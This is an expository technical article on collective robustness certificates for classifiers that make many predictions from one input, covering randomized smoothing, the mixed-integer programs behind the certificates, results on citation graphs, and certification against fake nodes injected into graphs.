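# Collective robustness of classifiers that make many predictions from one input

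## Why certifying each prediction separately understates robustness

A multi-output classifier returns a vector of labels for a single input, whereas most classifiers return one label. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, a tagger labels every word of a document, and a graph neural network can label every node of a graph, such as every paper in a citation network by its subject. As with ordinary classifiers, an attacker can often make the output wrong with a small change to the input, sometimes one too small for a person to notice. Researchers in collective robustness certification try to prove that at least a certain number of labels stay the same under any such change. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023), first presented in 2021, introduced the first certificate built for this purpose.

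An attacker without limits could swap the input for a different one, so every claim about robustness comes with a perturbation budget, a limit on the total change. For images, the budget usually limits the distance between the original and altered pictures, such as the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values). For graphs, it usually limits how many node attributes or edges the attacker may add or delete. In a poisoning attack, where the attacker tampers with the training data but not the test input, it limits how many training examples the attacker may tamper with. Most work fixes the budget and looks for the worst damage. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, also ask what budget an attacker needs to cause a given amount of damage.

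### Attacks and certificates

One way to measure robustness is to attack the model. A successful attack proves that the attacked predictions can fail, but an unsuccessful one proves very little, since a better attack may exist.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten different attacks on 22 segmentation models trained to resist attack, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Several of the training methods had good robustness figures in earlier papers. One model labelled 91% of pixels correctly on clean images from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset, but 0.00% under the combined attacks. Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, and the bounds in the earlier papers turned out to be very loose.

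A certificate bounds the same quantity from below. It is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks not yet invented. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the current definition, under which a certificate is sound but not complete: every certified prediction is stable, but an uncertified prediction may be stable too. Exact methods can determine whether any given prediction is stable, but they scale badly. As late as 2025, according to Massena and colleagues, the main competitions in neural network verification included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

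The true number of surviving predictions lies between the number that the best certificate guarantees and the number that survive the best attack. Part of this gap comes from weak proofs about individual predictions. Another, avoidable part comes from how researchers add those proofs up.

### Base certificates and randomized smoothing

Let x be the clean input, fₙ the n-th output of the classifier and yₙ its label at x. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) defines a base certificate for the n-th prediction as a set Hₙ of altered inputs x′ for which fₙ(x′) = yₙ provably holds. For inputs outside Hₙ, the outcome is unknown. The prediction is certified at a given budget if Hₙ contains every input that the attacker can reach within that budget. The naive count is the number of predictions certified in this way.

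Many base certificates come from randomized smoothing, a technique that works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's answers and no access to its weights. The recipe is short:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the most frequent label instead of the label for the clean input.

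Let q be the probability of that most frequent label under the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for q above one half the smoothed prediction cannot change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

σΦ⁻¹(q),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For q = 0.5 the radius is zero. With σ = 0.5 it is about 0.64 for q = 0.9 and about 1.16 for q = 0.99.

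If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and q changes by an amount that depends on the classifier. The proof therefore uses the worst case among all classifiers that return the label with probability q around x. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier whose probability of returning the label falls the most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the shift, it still returns the label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(q), and a label with more than half the probability must be the most frequent one. The radius cannot be larger, because for any longer δ, some classifier with the same q changes its answer. Knowing only q, one can thus prove stability on this ball around x and on nothing larger.

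More noise enlarges the radius for a given q, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers q and reduces accuracy. Practitioners can't compute q exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty. The chances of error accumulate across outputs, which is a serious problem in segmentation because it makes many thousands of predictions per input.

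Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the sampling usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per input. They cut this by nearly a factor of ten by doing most of the computation analytically. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 passes per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, smoothing then gave them a certified ratio, the share of predictions proven to stay unchanged, of 70%. They also tested a substitute that needs only one pass for the certification step but gives a weaker guarantee that, on average over inputs, at most 5% may be approved although the attacker has flipped the prediction. This may be a sensible tradeoff in practice, but it is not a base certificate in the sense used here, because it proves nothing about any particular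 input.

A multi-output classifier uses the same noisy copies for all its outputs, so one batch of noisy images gives an estimate of q, and hence a radius, for every pixel.

### One perturbation for all predictions

Now take an attacker who wants to change as many labels as possible. All the labels come from one shared input, so the attacker has to commit to one altered input x′ and live with its effect on every output. Let B be the set of altered inputs within the budget, and let I[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Three numbers are of interest, each a sum over all outputs n that the attacker targets:

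S = min over x′ in B of Σₙ I[fₙ(x′) = yₙ]

C = min over x′ in B of Σₙ I[x′ ∈ Hₙ]

N = Σₙ ( min over x′ in B of I[x′ ∈ Hₙ] )

S is the number of predictions that really survive the worst attack. It is usually out of reach, because computing it means searching through everything the network might do. C is the number that still have a valid base certificate under the worst single perturbation, and is therefore a collective certificate. N is the naive count. The central inequality, which Schuchardt and colleagues set out in the 2022 paper, is

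S ≥ C ≥ N.

The worst case of the sum is at least the sum of the separate worst cases. The step from S to C holds because a prediction with a valid certificate at x′ does not change at x′. The step from C to N holds because, for any x′ in B, each term I[x′ ∈ Hₙ] is at least its own minimum over B, so the sum of the terms is at least the sum of the minima. This includes the x′ that minimizes the sum.

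C and N differ only in the position of the minimum. With the minimum inside the sum, the attacker can use a different perturbation, with the full budget, for each prediction, which no real attacker can do. A collective certificate removes this extra power and so closes the gap between N and C. The gap between C and S comes from the base certificates and shrinks only when they improve.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. An input has two separate parts, and prediction P depends only on the left part while prediction Q depends only on the right. Each prediction withstands one change to its own part, but two changes can alter it. The attacker may make three changes in total.

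An attacker who can make three changes to the input can flip prediction P with two changes on the left, or prediction Q with two on the right. Certifying each prediction separately therefore counts neither as robust. But flipping both would take four changes, so at least one prediction will stay the same.

| Changes on the left | Changes on the right | Prediction P | Prediction Q |
|---|---|---|---|
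| 3 | 0 | falls | survives |
| 2 | 1 | falls | survives |
| 1 | 2 | survives | falls |
| 0 | 3 | survives | falls |

However the attacker splits the budget, one prediction survives, so C = 1.

The gap widens with the number of outputs. If each of 1,000 predictions depends on a separate part of the input and still takes two changes to flip, an attacker with three changes can flip only one. At least 999 predictions survive, but the naive count is zero. The naive count reaches zero at a budget of two changes, while the collective bound reaches it only at 2,000. No real model divides the input this neatly. In their graph paper, Schuchardt and colleagues describe the general situation as a budget allocation problem, in which the attacker could succeed against many different groups of nodes but not against all of them with the same budget.

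The naive count is still a valid lower bound, and sometimes it is exact. If P and Q depended on the same part of the input and the same two changes defeated both, zero would be the right answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) study ensembles trained on tampered data in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. They object only that the count is often far below the true value, and add that poisoning is collective by nature, since a tampered training set affects every later prediction. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same point and states that separate and collective certification assume the same attacker with the same budget. The collective bound is higher only because it leaves out attacks that were never possible.

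*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies language models against poisoned training data and uses a collective certificate for conversations of several turns. In these conversations, the attacker succeeds only by maintaining the desired change from turn to turn, with one budget for all the prompts.

### How many survive, and which ones

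In the example with P and Q, one prediction always survives, but the attacker chooses which, so neither P nor Q has a guarantee of its own. This is easy to forget when a collective certificate is given as a percentage. A proof that 98% of the pixels in a street scene keep their labels does not rule out an attack that changes the label of every pixel of a distant pedestrian.

Some evidence supports that worry. Halmosi and colleagues found that attacks often succeed on small objects even where they fail on large ones, and that pixel accuracy and other common measures barely reflect the damage. Their results concern attacks, not certificates, but counting pixels gives small objects little weight in both cases.

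The remedy is to choose which outputs to target, since the sums above can run over any subset of them. Summing over only the pedestrian's pixels gives a bound on how many of those pixels keep their predicted labels. With a single output, as Chen and colleagues note, the collective certificate reduces to the ordinary guarantee for that prediction. A certificate alone shows that a label does not change, but the label may have been wrong to begin with. Chen and colleagues therefore also sum over only the predictions that were correct on clean data, which gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

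Collective certification also gives no advantage in determining whether every prediction survives. If C equals the total number of outputs, then every x′ in B lies in every Hₙ, so the naive count also equals the total. Collective certification can improve on the naive count only when the attacker can break some predictions but not all of them at once.

### When the collective bound gains nothing

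In the most common situation, the inequality C ≥ N is an equality. There, every base certificate is a ball around the clean input, with its own radius rₙ, measured in the same norm as the budget. For example, suppose three predictions have radii 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the budget is 0.6. An attacker who moves a distance of 0.6 in any direction ends up outside both smaller balls but inside the largest, so one certificate remains valid. The naive count is also one, because only one radius exceeds 0.6. Schuchardt and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that this happens for any number of balls, with both C and N equal to the number of radii greater than the budget.

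The result follows from the balls being nested. A perturbed input outside a larger ball is also outside all the smaller ones, so the attacker never has to choose between targets. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so the radius doesn't show where in the input a prediction is vulnerable.

Cohen and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere can yield only a ball when q is all one knows. If every output of a segmentation network is smoothed with the same noise, even an elaborate optimization over the resulting radii will therefore give the same count as the naive method.

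The same rule applies to the two-prediction example. If the only known facts were that P and Q each withstand one change and may fail after two, their certificates would be identical balls. The same two changes might then alter both predictions, so the bound would be zero. One prediction is guaranteed to survive only because P and Q are also known to depend on different parts of the input. Any improvement on the naive count needs similar information about how the outputs depend on the input. This information can come from each output's receptive field, which is the part of the input that can influence it, or from certificates that are stronger in some directions than in others.

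### Solving the attacker's problem

One can list the attacker's options by hand for two predictions, but not for thousands of nodes or pixels. Most collective certificates therefore use an optimization program for the search, usually a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). An MILP minimizes or maximizes a linear objective under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers.

The small example fits into a few lines. Let a and b be the numbers of changes on the left and on the right. Let s be 1 if P loses its certificate and 0 if it keeps it, and let t do the same for Q. The attacker's problem is then:

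minimize 2 − s − t

subject to a ≥ 2s, b ≥ 2t, a + b ≤ 3,

with a and b non-negative whole numbers and s and t either 0 or 1.

The constraint a ≥ 2s lets the attacker set s to 1 only after making two changes on the left. The minimum is 1, as the table showed. The simplest version of Schuchardt and colleagues' first collective certificate has this form, with one budget variable per node, one yes-or-no variable per prediction, and a constraint that adds up the changes inside each prediction's receptive field.

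MILPs are also a standard tool for verifying neural networks directly. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes this use, in which the program encodes the network itself, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that the perturbation might switch on or off. A collective program takes the base certificates as given instead of encoding the network, so a model of any size enters only through numbers such as the threshold of two changes above.

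The whole-number requirement makes these programs NP-hard in general, and the solution time can grow very quickly with the number of outputs or the budget. The usual approach is to solve the linear relaxation, which keeps the objective and the constraints but lets the whole-number variables take fractional values. Solvers handle the resulting linear program in polynomial time.

The guarantee remains sound when the relaxed problem allows fractions, even though a prediction cannot partly survive. The relaxation keeps every attack that was possible before and adds options that no real attacker has. A minimum over a larger set of options can only be lower or equal, so the relaxed value is a safe lower bound on the number of predictions that survive. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of such methods, notes that in network verification, too, one can trust every certification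 obtained from a relaxation, though some robust cases will go unproven.

In the example, the relaxed attacker makes two changes on the left and one on the right, which gives s = 1 and t = 0.5. The bound drops from 1 to 0.5, and this difference between the two optimal values is the integrality gap. The gap does not weaken the guarantee here, because the number of survivors is a whole number, so if it is at least 0.5, it is at least 1.

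Overestimating the minimum number of surviving predictions would make the certificate invalid. This can happen if a solver runs out of time on the original MILP and returns the best attack it has found so far, because a stronger attack may still exist and leave fewer predictions intact. The number that can be reported from an unfinished run is the solver's proven lower bound on the minimum.

Relaxation can make the collective certificate weaker than simply counting the predictions that are certified individually. Suppose ten predictions all depend on the same part of the input, and each withstands four changes and fails only at five. With a budget of three changes, all ten are safe, so the simple count is ten. The relaxed attacker, however, can make all three changes in that part and count three fifths of each prediction as broken, six in total, which leaves a bound of four. Schuchardt and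 colleagues met this problem in both papers. Before optimizing, they count the predictions whose base certificates already cover the whole budget, remove them from the program, and let the relaxed attacker work only on the rest.

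## Node classification on citation graphs

In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. Each node has a long list of attributes, usually one yes-or-no entry for each word in a vocabulary, showing whether the paper contains that word. The classifier receives the whole graph and the subjects of a few papers, and predicts the subjects of all the others. It uses the citations as well as the words, so changing one paper can change the predictions for papers around it.

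Schuchardt and colleagues presented their first collective certificate at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in May 2021, and tested it mainly on citation graphs. The certificate combines guarantees for single nodes, which three of them had helped develop in the previous two years.

### Certificates for one node at a time

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first such guarantee. They choose one target node and look for the attribute changes that most reduce its margin, which is the score of its current label minus the score of a rival label. If the margin stays above zero for every rival, the prediction cannot change. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so they replace the network's nonlinear steps with linear constraints that also allow some outputs the network cannot produce, which gives a lower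 bound on the margin. An attacker can also affect the target by changing its neighbours' attributes, so the method limits both the total number of changes and the number at any one node.

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) considers changes to the edges. Its algorithm determines exactly whether a prediction can change when only the number of edge changes per node is limited. Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so this paper too computes a lower bound in that case.

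Both methods work only for a small class of models. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, removed this restriction by adapting randomized smoothing to binary data. An edge either exists or doesn't, so they flip entries at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Real graphs have very few of the edges they could have. Flipping every possible edge with a probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges to Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers, or 28 per paper, where the average paper has six. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, one for deleting entries that exist and a much smaller one for adding entries that don't.

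The guarantee is easy to work out when the noise only deletes. Suppose it deletes each attribute with probability 0.6, and the attacker deletes r attributes. With probability 0.6ʳ, the noise would have deleted the same r attributes anyway, and the noisy copies of the clean graph then look exactly like noisy copies of the attacked one. If a node gets its usual label in a share q of the clean copies, only a share 1 − q gives some other label. Among the attacked copies, the share with another label is therefore at most

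(1 − q) / 0.6ʳ.

The prediction is safe while this value is below one half. For q = 0.99, the value is 0.36 at seven deletions and 0.60 at eight, so the guarantee holds for up to seven deletions.

Seven deletions is a small guarantee for a node that keeps its label in 99% of the copies, especially since deletions anywhere in the graph count toward it. If every node had the same guarantee, the naive count would drop to zero at a budget of eight, even though eight deleted words can only affect the papers near them.

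### Message passing and receptive fields

Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node v has a list of numbers hᵥ, which starts out as its attributes. In each layer, the node receives a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up and uses the sum to update its own numbers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, write one layer as

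mᵥ = Σ M(hᵥ, h_w, e_vw), summed over all neighbours w of v,

new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, mᵥ).

Here e_vw stands for the attributes of the edge between v and w, and the network learns the functions M and U in training.

After one layer, the numbers at a node depend on its own attributes and those of its direct neighbours. The second layer adds the attributes of the neighbours' neighbours. After k layers, the numbers depend only on what is within k hops of the node. This k-hop neighbourhood is the node's receptive field. All the networks that Schuchardt and colleagues tested have two layers, so the predicted subject of a paper depends only on the paper itself, the papers linked to it and the papers linked to those.

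Outputs of this kind are strictly local, meaning that no change outside the receptive field affects them. Many image models are only softly local, as each output depends mainly on nearby pixels but a little on all the others. The 2021 certificate offers no advantage for such models.

A base certificate alone does not use locality, because it limits the number of changes in the whole graph. Schuchardt and colleagues prove a lemma that allows one to count only the changes inside the receptive field of node n when checking whether n's certificate is still valid after an attack. The proof compares the clean graph, the attacked graph and a hybrid that equals the attacked graph inside the receptive field and the clean graph everywhere else.

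1. The attacked graph and the hybrid differ only outside the receptive field, so the network gives node n the same label on both.
2. The hybrid and the clean graph differ only inside the receptive field. If the base certificate covers that number of changes, node n has the same label on these two graphs as well.
3. The label on the attacked graph is therefore the label on the clean graph.

For example, suppose the attacker deletes 500 words across the graph, but only five within two hops of the node with a guarantee of seven deletions. The base certificate doesn't cover 500 deletions, but the hybrid contains only the five nearby ones, so the certificate applies and the node keeps its label.

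### The program for one type of change

Suppose first that the attacker may only add attributes, at most r in total. Four quantities describe the problem:

- bₘ is the number of attributes that the attacker adds at node m. Together these numbers form the budget vector b.
- ψₙₘ is 1 if node m lies in the receptive field of node n, and 0 if it doesn't.
- pₙ is the smallest number of additions that the base certificate of node n does not cover. A guarantee of up to seven additions gives pₙ = 8.
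- tₙ is 1 if node n has lost its certificate, and 0 if it still has it.

By the lemma, only Σₘ ψₙₘbₘ additions matter for node n, and its certificate stays valid as long as this number is below pₙ. The collective certificate is the smallest number of valid certificates that any allocation of the budget can leave. With T as the set of target nodes and |T| as its size, the MILP is:

minimize |T| − Σₙ tₙ, summed over the nodes n in T

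subject to Σₘ ψₙₘbₘ ≥ pₙtₙ for every node n,

Σₘ bₘ ≤ r,

with every bₘ a non-negative whole number and every tₙ either 0 or 1.

As in the program for P and Q, tₙ can be 1 only if the attacker makes enough additions in the receptive field of node n. The program optimizes over how many words to add at each node, not which ones, because the base certificate depends only on these counts.

A small case with overlapping receptive fields can be solved by hand. It has three predictions and four cells, and each cell has many attributes. Prediction A depends on cells 1 and 2, B on cells 2 and 3, and C only on cell 4. Each prediction loses its certificate after two changes in its receptive field, and the attacker may make three changes in total. The naive count is zero because no base certificate covers three changes. The table lists some of the ways the attacker can distribute these changes among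 the cells.

| Changes in cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | In the field of A | In the field of B | In the field of C | Certificates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker's best target is cell 2, where every change counts against both A and B, so two changes there break both certificates. Breaking C takes two changes in cell 4, which don't count against A or B, so breaking C and one other prediction would take at least four changes. The attacker can therefore break two certificates but not three, and the MILP certifies one prediction.

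In the linear relaxation, the attacker makes the same two changes in cell 2 and the third in cell 4, which gives t_C = 0.5. The t values then sum to 2.5, so the bound is 0.5. No fractional attack does better. Changes in the field of A and changes in the field of C are in different cells, so they total at most three, and 2t_A + 2t_C ≤ 3. Since t_B cannot exceed 1, the sum is at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. As before, 0.5 rounds up to one, so the relaxation does not weaken the final bound here.

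Overlap reduces the number of changes an attack needs. If A read only cell 1 and B only cell 3, breaking any two certificates would take four changes, and two predictions would survive instead of one. The gain from a collective certificate therefore depends on the shape of the graph as well as the strength of the base certificates.

### Several types of change and limits on single nodes

A real attacker might delete words and citations together. Schuchardt and colleagues set separate budgets for added attributes, deleted attributes, added edges and deleted edges. A single threshold pₙ can no longer describe a node's robustness, because a node that tolerates four deleted words may tolerate only two if a citation is also deleted.

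Suppose, for example, that a base certificate covers up to four deleted words if no citation is missing, up to two if one citation is missing, and none of the cases with two or more missing citations. The smallest combinations that it fails to cover are

(5 words, 0 citations), (3 words, 1 citation) and (0 words, 2 citations).

These three points form the Pareto front, which consists of the combinations of changes that the certificate doesn't cover but would cover with any one change fewer. The node loses its certificate exactly when its receptive field contains at least as many changes of every type as one of these points. Four word changes and one citation change exceed the second point, so the node loses its certificate. With two word changes and one citation change, it keeps the certificate because they reach none of the three points.

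Existing base certificates only test whether a prediction is provably robust for a given combination of budgets. To find the front, Schuchardt and colleagues start at zero changes, add one change at a time in every possible direction until the test fails, and then discard every point that exceeds another. They do this once per node and reuse the result for every budget.

The MILP encodes the rule with extra yes-or-no variables. Let P_id be the number of changes of type d at point i of the front of node n. The constraints are

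P_id · Q_id ≤ number of changes of type d in the receptive field of n,

sᵢ ≤ Q_id for every type d,

tₙ ≤ Σᵢ sᵢ.

Q_id can be 1 only if there are enough changes of type d to reach point i. The variable sᵢ can be 1 only if there are enough changes of every type to reach point i, and tₙ only if the attack reaches at least one point. The program's size grows in proportion to the number of points on all the fronts plus the numbers of nodes and edges. For one type of change on Citeseer, a citation graph with 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges, Schuchardt and colleagues' formula gives about 23,000 variables and 52,000 constraints.

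Allowing several types of change introduces a new source of error in the relaxation. In the example above, deleting two words and one citation leaves the certificate intact. But the relaxed program can set the three values of s to 0.4, 0.67 and 0.5, because the attack goes part of the way to each point. These values add up to more than 1, so tₙ can be 1, and the program counts a certified node as entirely broken. The bound can therefore be much lower than the true optimum.

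Two further restrictions make the attacker more realistic. A local budget limits the changes at each single node, and a number σ limits how many nodes the attacker controls. For these, the program needs a yes-or-no variable aₘ for each node, which is 1 if the attacker controls it:

bₘ ≤ aₘ · (local budget of m), Σₘ aₘ ≤ σ.

To change an edge, the attacker must control at least one of the two nodes it connects. The base certificate does not need to support such restrictions, because the program enforces them.

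In the example with A, B and C, suppose that the attacker may change each cell only once. C depends on a single cell, so at most one change can affect it, and at least one prediction survives however large the total budget is. If the attacker also controls only two cells, the best attack changes cells 1 and 2, which breaks only A, so B and C survive. If the attacker controls only one cell, all three predictions survive.

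### Results on five graphs

In their 2021 experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues used three citation graphs. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, Citeseer is slightly smaller, and PubMed has 19,717 nodes and 44,324 edges. They also used two graphs built from text collections, Reuters-21578 and WebKB, with fewer than 900 nodes each. They used twenty nodes per class for training and validation and computed certificates for all the others. They repeated each experiment five times with different splits of the data.

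The classifiers were five kinds of two-layer graph network, with the graph convolutional network (GCN) as the standard case. The base certificates came from either the smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues or the linear bounds of Zügner and Günnemann. With the linear bounds, the attacker could add at most 21 attributes per node. For a GCN and one type of change, the table gives the average certifiable radius, which summarizes how large a total budget the certificates can handle. The time is for one collective certificate at one budget.

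| Graph | Base certificate | Type of change | Naive count | Collective certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | smoothing | deleted attributes | 7.18 | 351.73 | 0.29 s |
| Reuters-21578 | smoothing | deleted attributes | 6.54 | 265.62 | 0.11 s |
| WebKB | smoothing | deleted attributes | 8.08 | 309.32 | 0.12 s |
| Citeseer | linear bounds | added attributes | 17.12 | 971.36 | 0.39 s |

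These are 38- to 57-fold increases from the same base certificates. Cora-ML had the highest certified ratios when single certificates were counted, but PubMed had the highest with the collective certificate. Schuchardt and colleagues attribute this change in ranking to differences in graph structure, which fits the role of overlap in the example above.

In another experiment on Cora-ML, the attacker could delete attributes and edges in the same attack. The naive count certified at least 50% of the nodes against up to six attribute deletions, and the collective certificate did so against up to 39. When the attacker could add as well as delete attributes, the collective certificate guaranteed 30% to 60% of the nodes at some budgets where the naive count was zero.

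Better base certificates led to better collective ones. On Cora-ML, a network with soft medoid aggregation, designed to resist attacks, reached a certified ratio of 88.3% at 21 attribute deletions, against 76.9% for the ordinary GCN. RGCN, also designed for robustness, reached only 74%. Chen, Marussy and colleagues later computed tighter bounds for single nodes in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) and described how to use them in the 2021 program. These bounds apply to the original network instead of a smoothed one and hold with certainty.

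Restrictions on single nodes also helped. With a total budget of 1,000 edge deletions, about an eighth of the edges in Cora-ML, a limit of one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio. When Schuchardt and colleagues limited the number of nodes the attacker controlled, the certified ratio eventually stopped falling as they allowed more deletions in total. The attacker had run out of nodes to attack from, much as C stays out of reach when each cell can change only once.

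All these results come from the linear relaxation. To see how loose the relaxation is, Schuchardt and colleagues also solved the full MILP for one GCN on Cora-ML. As the budget grew, the solving time rose from 0.35 seconds to 94 hours for attribute deletions and from 0.24 seconds to 64 hours for edge deletions. They had to stop at eight attribute deletions and twelve edge deletions. Within these budgets, the integrality gap was at most 4 percentage points for attributes and 4.3 for edges. The relaxation took seconds to minutes in all the experiments, and the slowest reported case, PubMed, took 336 seconds per certificate.

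The small gap between the relaxation and the full MILP is well supported only for small budgets and one type of change. The gap seemed to grow slightly with the budget, and most of the gains in the table are at budgets in the hundreds. The relaxation could also be less accurate with several types of change, where Schuchardt and colleagues did not measure the gap. A larger gap there would only mean that the full MILP could certify more nodes than they reported.

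### What an average radius of 351 means

The jump from 7.18 to 351.73 is the most striking result of the paper, and it is easy to misread. Let ω(r) be the certified ratio at a total budget of r changes. Schuchardt and colleagues define the average certifiable radius as

r̄ = Σ r·ω(r) / Σ ω(r),

where both sums run over all budgets r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is an average over budgets, and each budget counts in proportion to the share of nodes certified at it. It isn't an average over nodes.

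A small share of nodes whose guarantees hold at large budgets can therefore dominate the average radius. If a certificate guarantees every node at budgets from 0 to 9, and then 10% of the nodes at every budget from 10 to 1,000, the average radius is 459, although nine in ten nodes lose their guarantee at the tenth change. Without the guarantees at budgets above 9, the average would be 4.5.

The certified ratio never rises as the budget grows, so the average can be at most half of the largest budget at which any guarantee remains. The collective certificate's average on Citeseer is 351.73, so this largest budget must be at least 704 deletions. For the naive count, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 15. The figure of 351.73 does not mean that all nodes, or even half of them, survive 351 deletions.

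In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), Sun, Mao and colleagues found a related weakness in another measure, the plain average of the certified radii of all inputs, which many researchers use to compare smoothed classifiers. They proved that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. In their experiments, training methods that raised the average made models consistently less robust on hard inputs.

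The measure in the graph paper gives even more weight to easy cases. If 99 nodes have a radius of 0 and one has a radius of 100, the plain average is 1, but the formula above gives about 25, because a node with a large radius counts at many budgets, including the largest ones.

The certified ratio at a fixed budget is a better guide to what a user gets than the average radius. On Cora-ML, the number of deletions at a certified ratio of 50% rises from six to 39, a factor of 6.5. The average radius on Citeseer rises by a factor of 49, but the two factors aren't directly comparable because they come from different graphs and different attackers. The budget also applies to the entire graph, so 351 deletions on Citeseer amount to one deleted word for every six papers.

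### Why the full program is tight

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the MILP is tight when the smoothing method is the base certificate. This means that no other method using only the label probabilities under noise and the receptive field of each output can guarantee that more predictions stay unchanged.

For any attack beyond the single-node certificate's limit, some classifier with the same label probabilities changes its prediction. A multi-output classifier may use a different function for each output, so one can combine these worst cases into a single model in which every prediction with tₙ = 1 fails under the same attack. This model has the same label probabilities and receptive fields as the real one, so a method that uses only this information must allow for these failures.

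The assembled model need not resemble a trained network. A real graph network uses the same functions M and U at every node, and a method that took this into account might guarantee more. The certificate is also tight only for the full MILP, not for the relaxed values in the experiments. The 2022 paper by Schuchardt and colleagues gives a more general certificate, which includes this one as a special case when both use the same kind of noise.

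### Added edges

The lemma requires a receptive field that contains everything that could influence the prediction under any permitted attack. Deleting edges doesn't violate this requirement, because it can only shrink a neighbourhood. But by adding a single edge, an attacker can connect even the most distant paper in the graph directly to the target.

The program would be valid only if it set ψₙₘ to 1 for every pair of nodes, so every change would count against every prediction. An attacker with budget r could then break all the certificates with pₙ ≤ r at once, and the minimum would equal the naive count. In the example with A, B and C, all three predictions would depend on all four cells, and any two changes would break all three.

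Schuchardt and colleagues exclude edge additions from their experiments, arguing that they are harder to certify and matter less in practice. The second reason is doubtful for citation graphs, where the author of a new paper can cite anything but can hardly remove a reference from someone else's published paper.

Later work on single nodes does cover added edges. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) addresses whether a prediction stays the same under every permitted combination of edge insertions and deletions. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) belongs to the same line of research. Stronger guarantees for single nodes raise the naive count, but the 2021 program can improve on that count only when receptive fields are fixed, which they are not when edges can be added. According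 to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), certified methods for graphs still covered only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets as of June 2026. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes certificates against test-time attacks on graphs as well researched and studies tampered training data instead.

The same obstacle arises when an attacker adds whole nodes, such as fake papers with their own citations, because each new node brings new edges. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the 2021 certificate does not apply to this attack, and replaces that certificate's fixed receptive fields with a bound on the probability that a fake node's messages reach each prediction.

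## Fake nodes added to a graph

In a graph injection attack, the attacker adds fake nodes with any attributes and links them to real nodes, without needing control of the nodes already in the graph. For example, an attacker who cannot edit existing papers in a citation graph can still publish new ones, and an attacker can create fake accounts in an online shop or social network. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that doubled the error rate with one fake node and one edge.

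Lai and colleagues presented the first collective certificate for this attack at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. After the model is trained, the attacker adds up to ρ fake nodes with at most τ edges each, including any edges between fake nodes. The number of edges is limited because the attacker needs to stay unnoticed. In a citation graph, for example, a new paper that cited half of the other papers would stand out.

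The 2021 program relies on fixed receptive fields, but new edges change them. A single link to a paper with 50 neighbours puts a fake node within two hops of all 50. However, the attacker has only ρτ links for the whole graph, too few to surround every target. A collective certificate can use this limit if it measures how much each link can contribute to changing a prediction.

### Deleting nodes as well as edges

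Both papers use randomized smoothing with noise that only makes deletions, removing each edge with probability p_edge and each node with probability p_node. A deleted node loses all its edges but still gets a label, based on its own attributes.

The separate certificate in the 2023 paper depends on P, the probability that the noise removes every fake edge in the graph. In the copies where this happens, the fake nodes cannot influence anything. Let g be the gap between the two most frequent labels, that is, the share of clean noisy copies with the top label minus the share with the runner-up. In the worst case, all the copies with a surviving fake edge vote for the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

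P·g > 1 − P.

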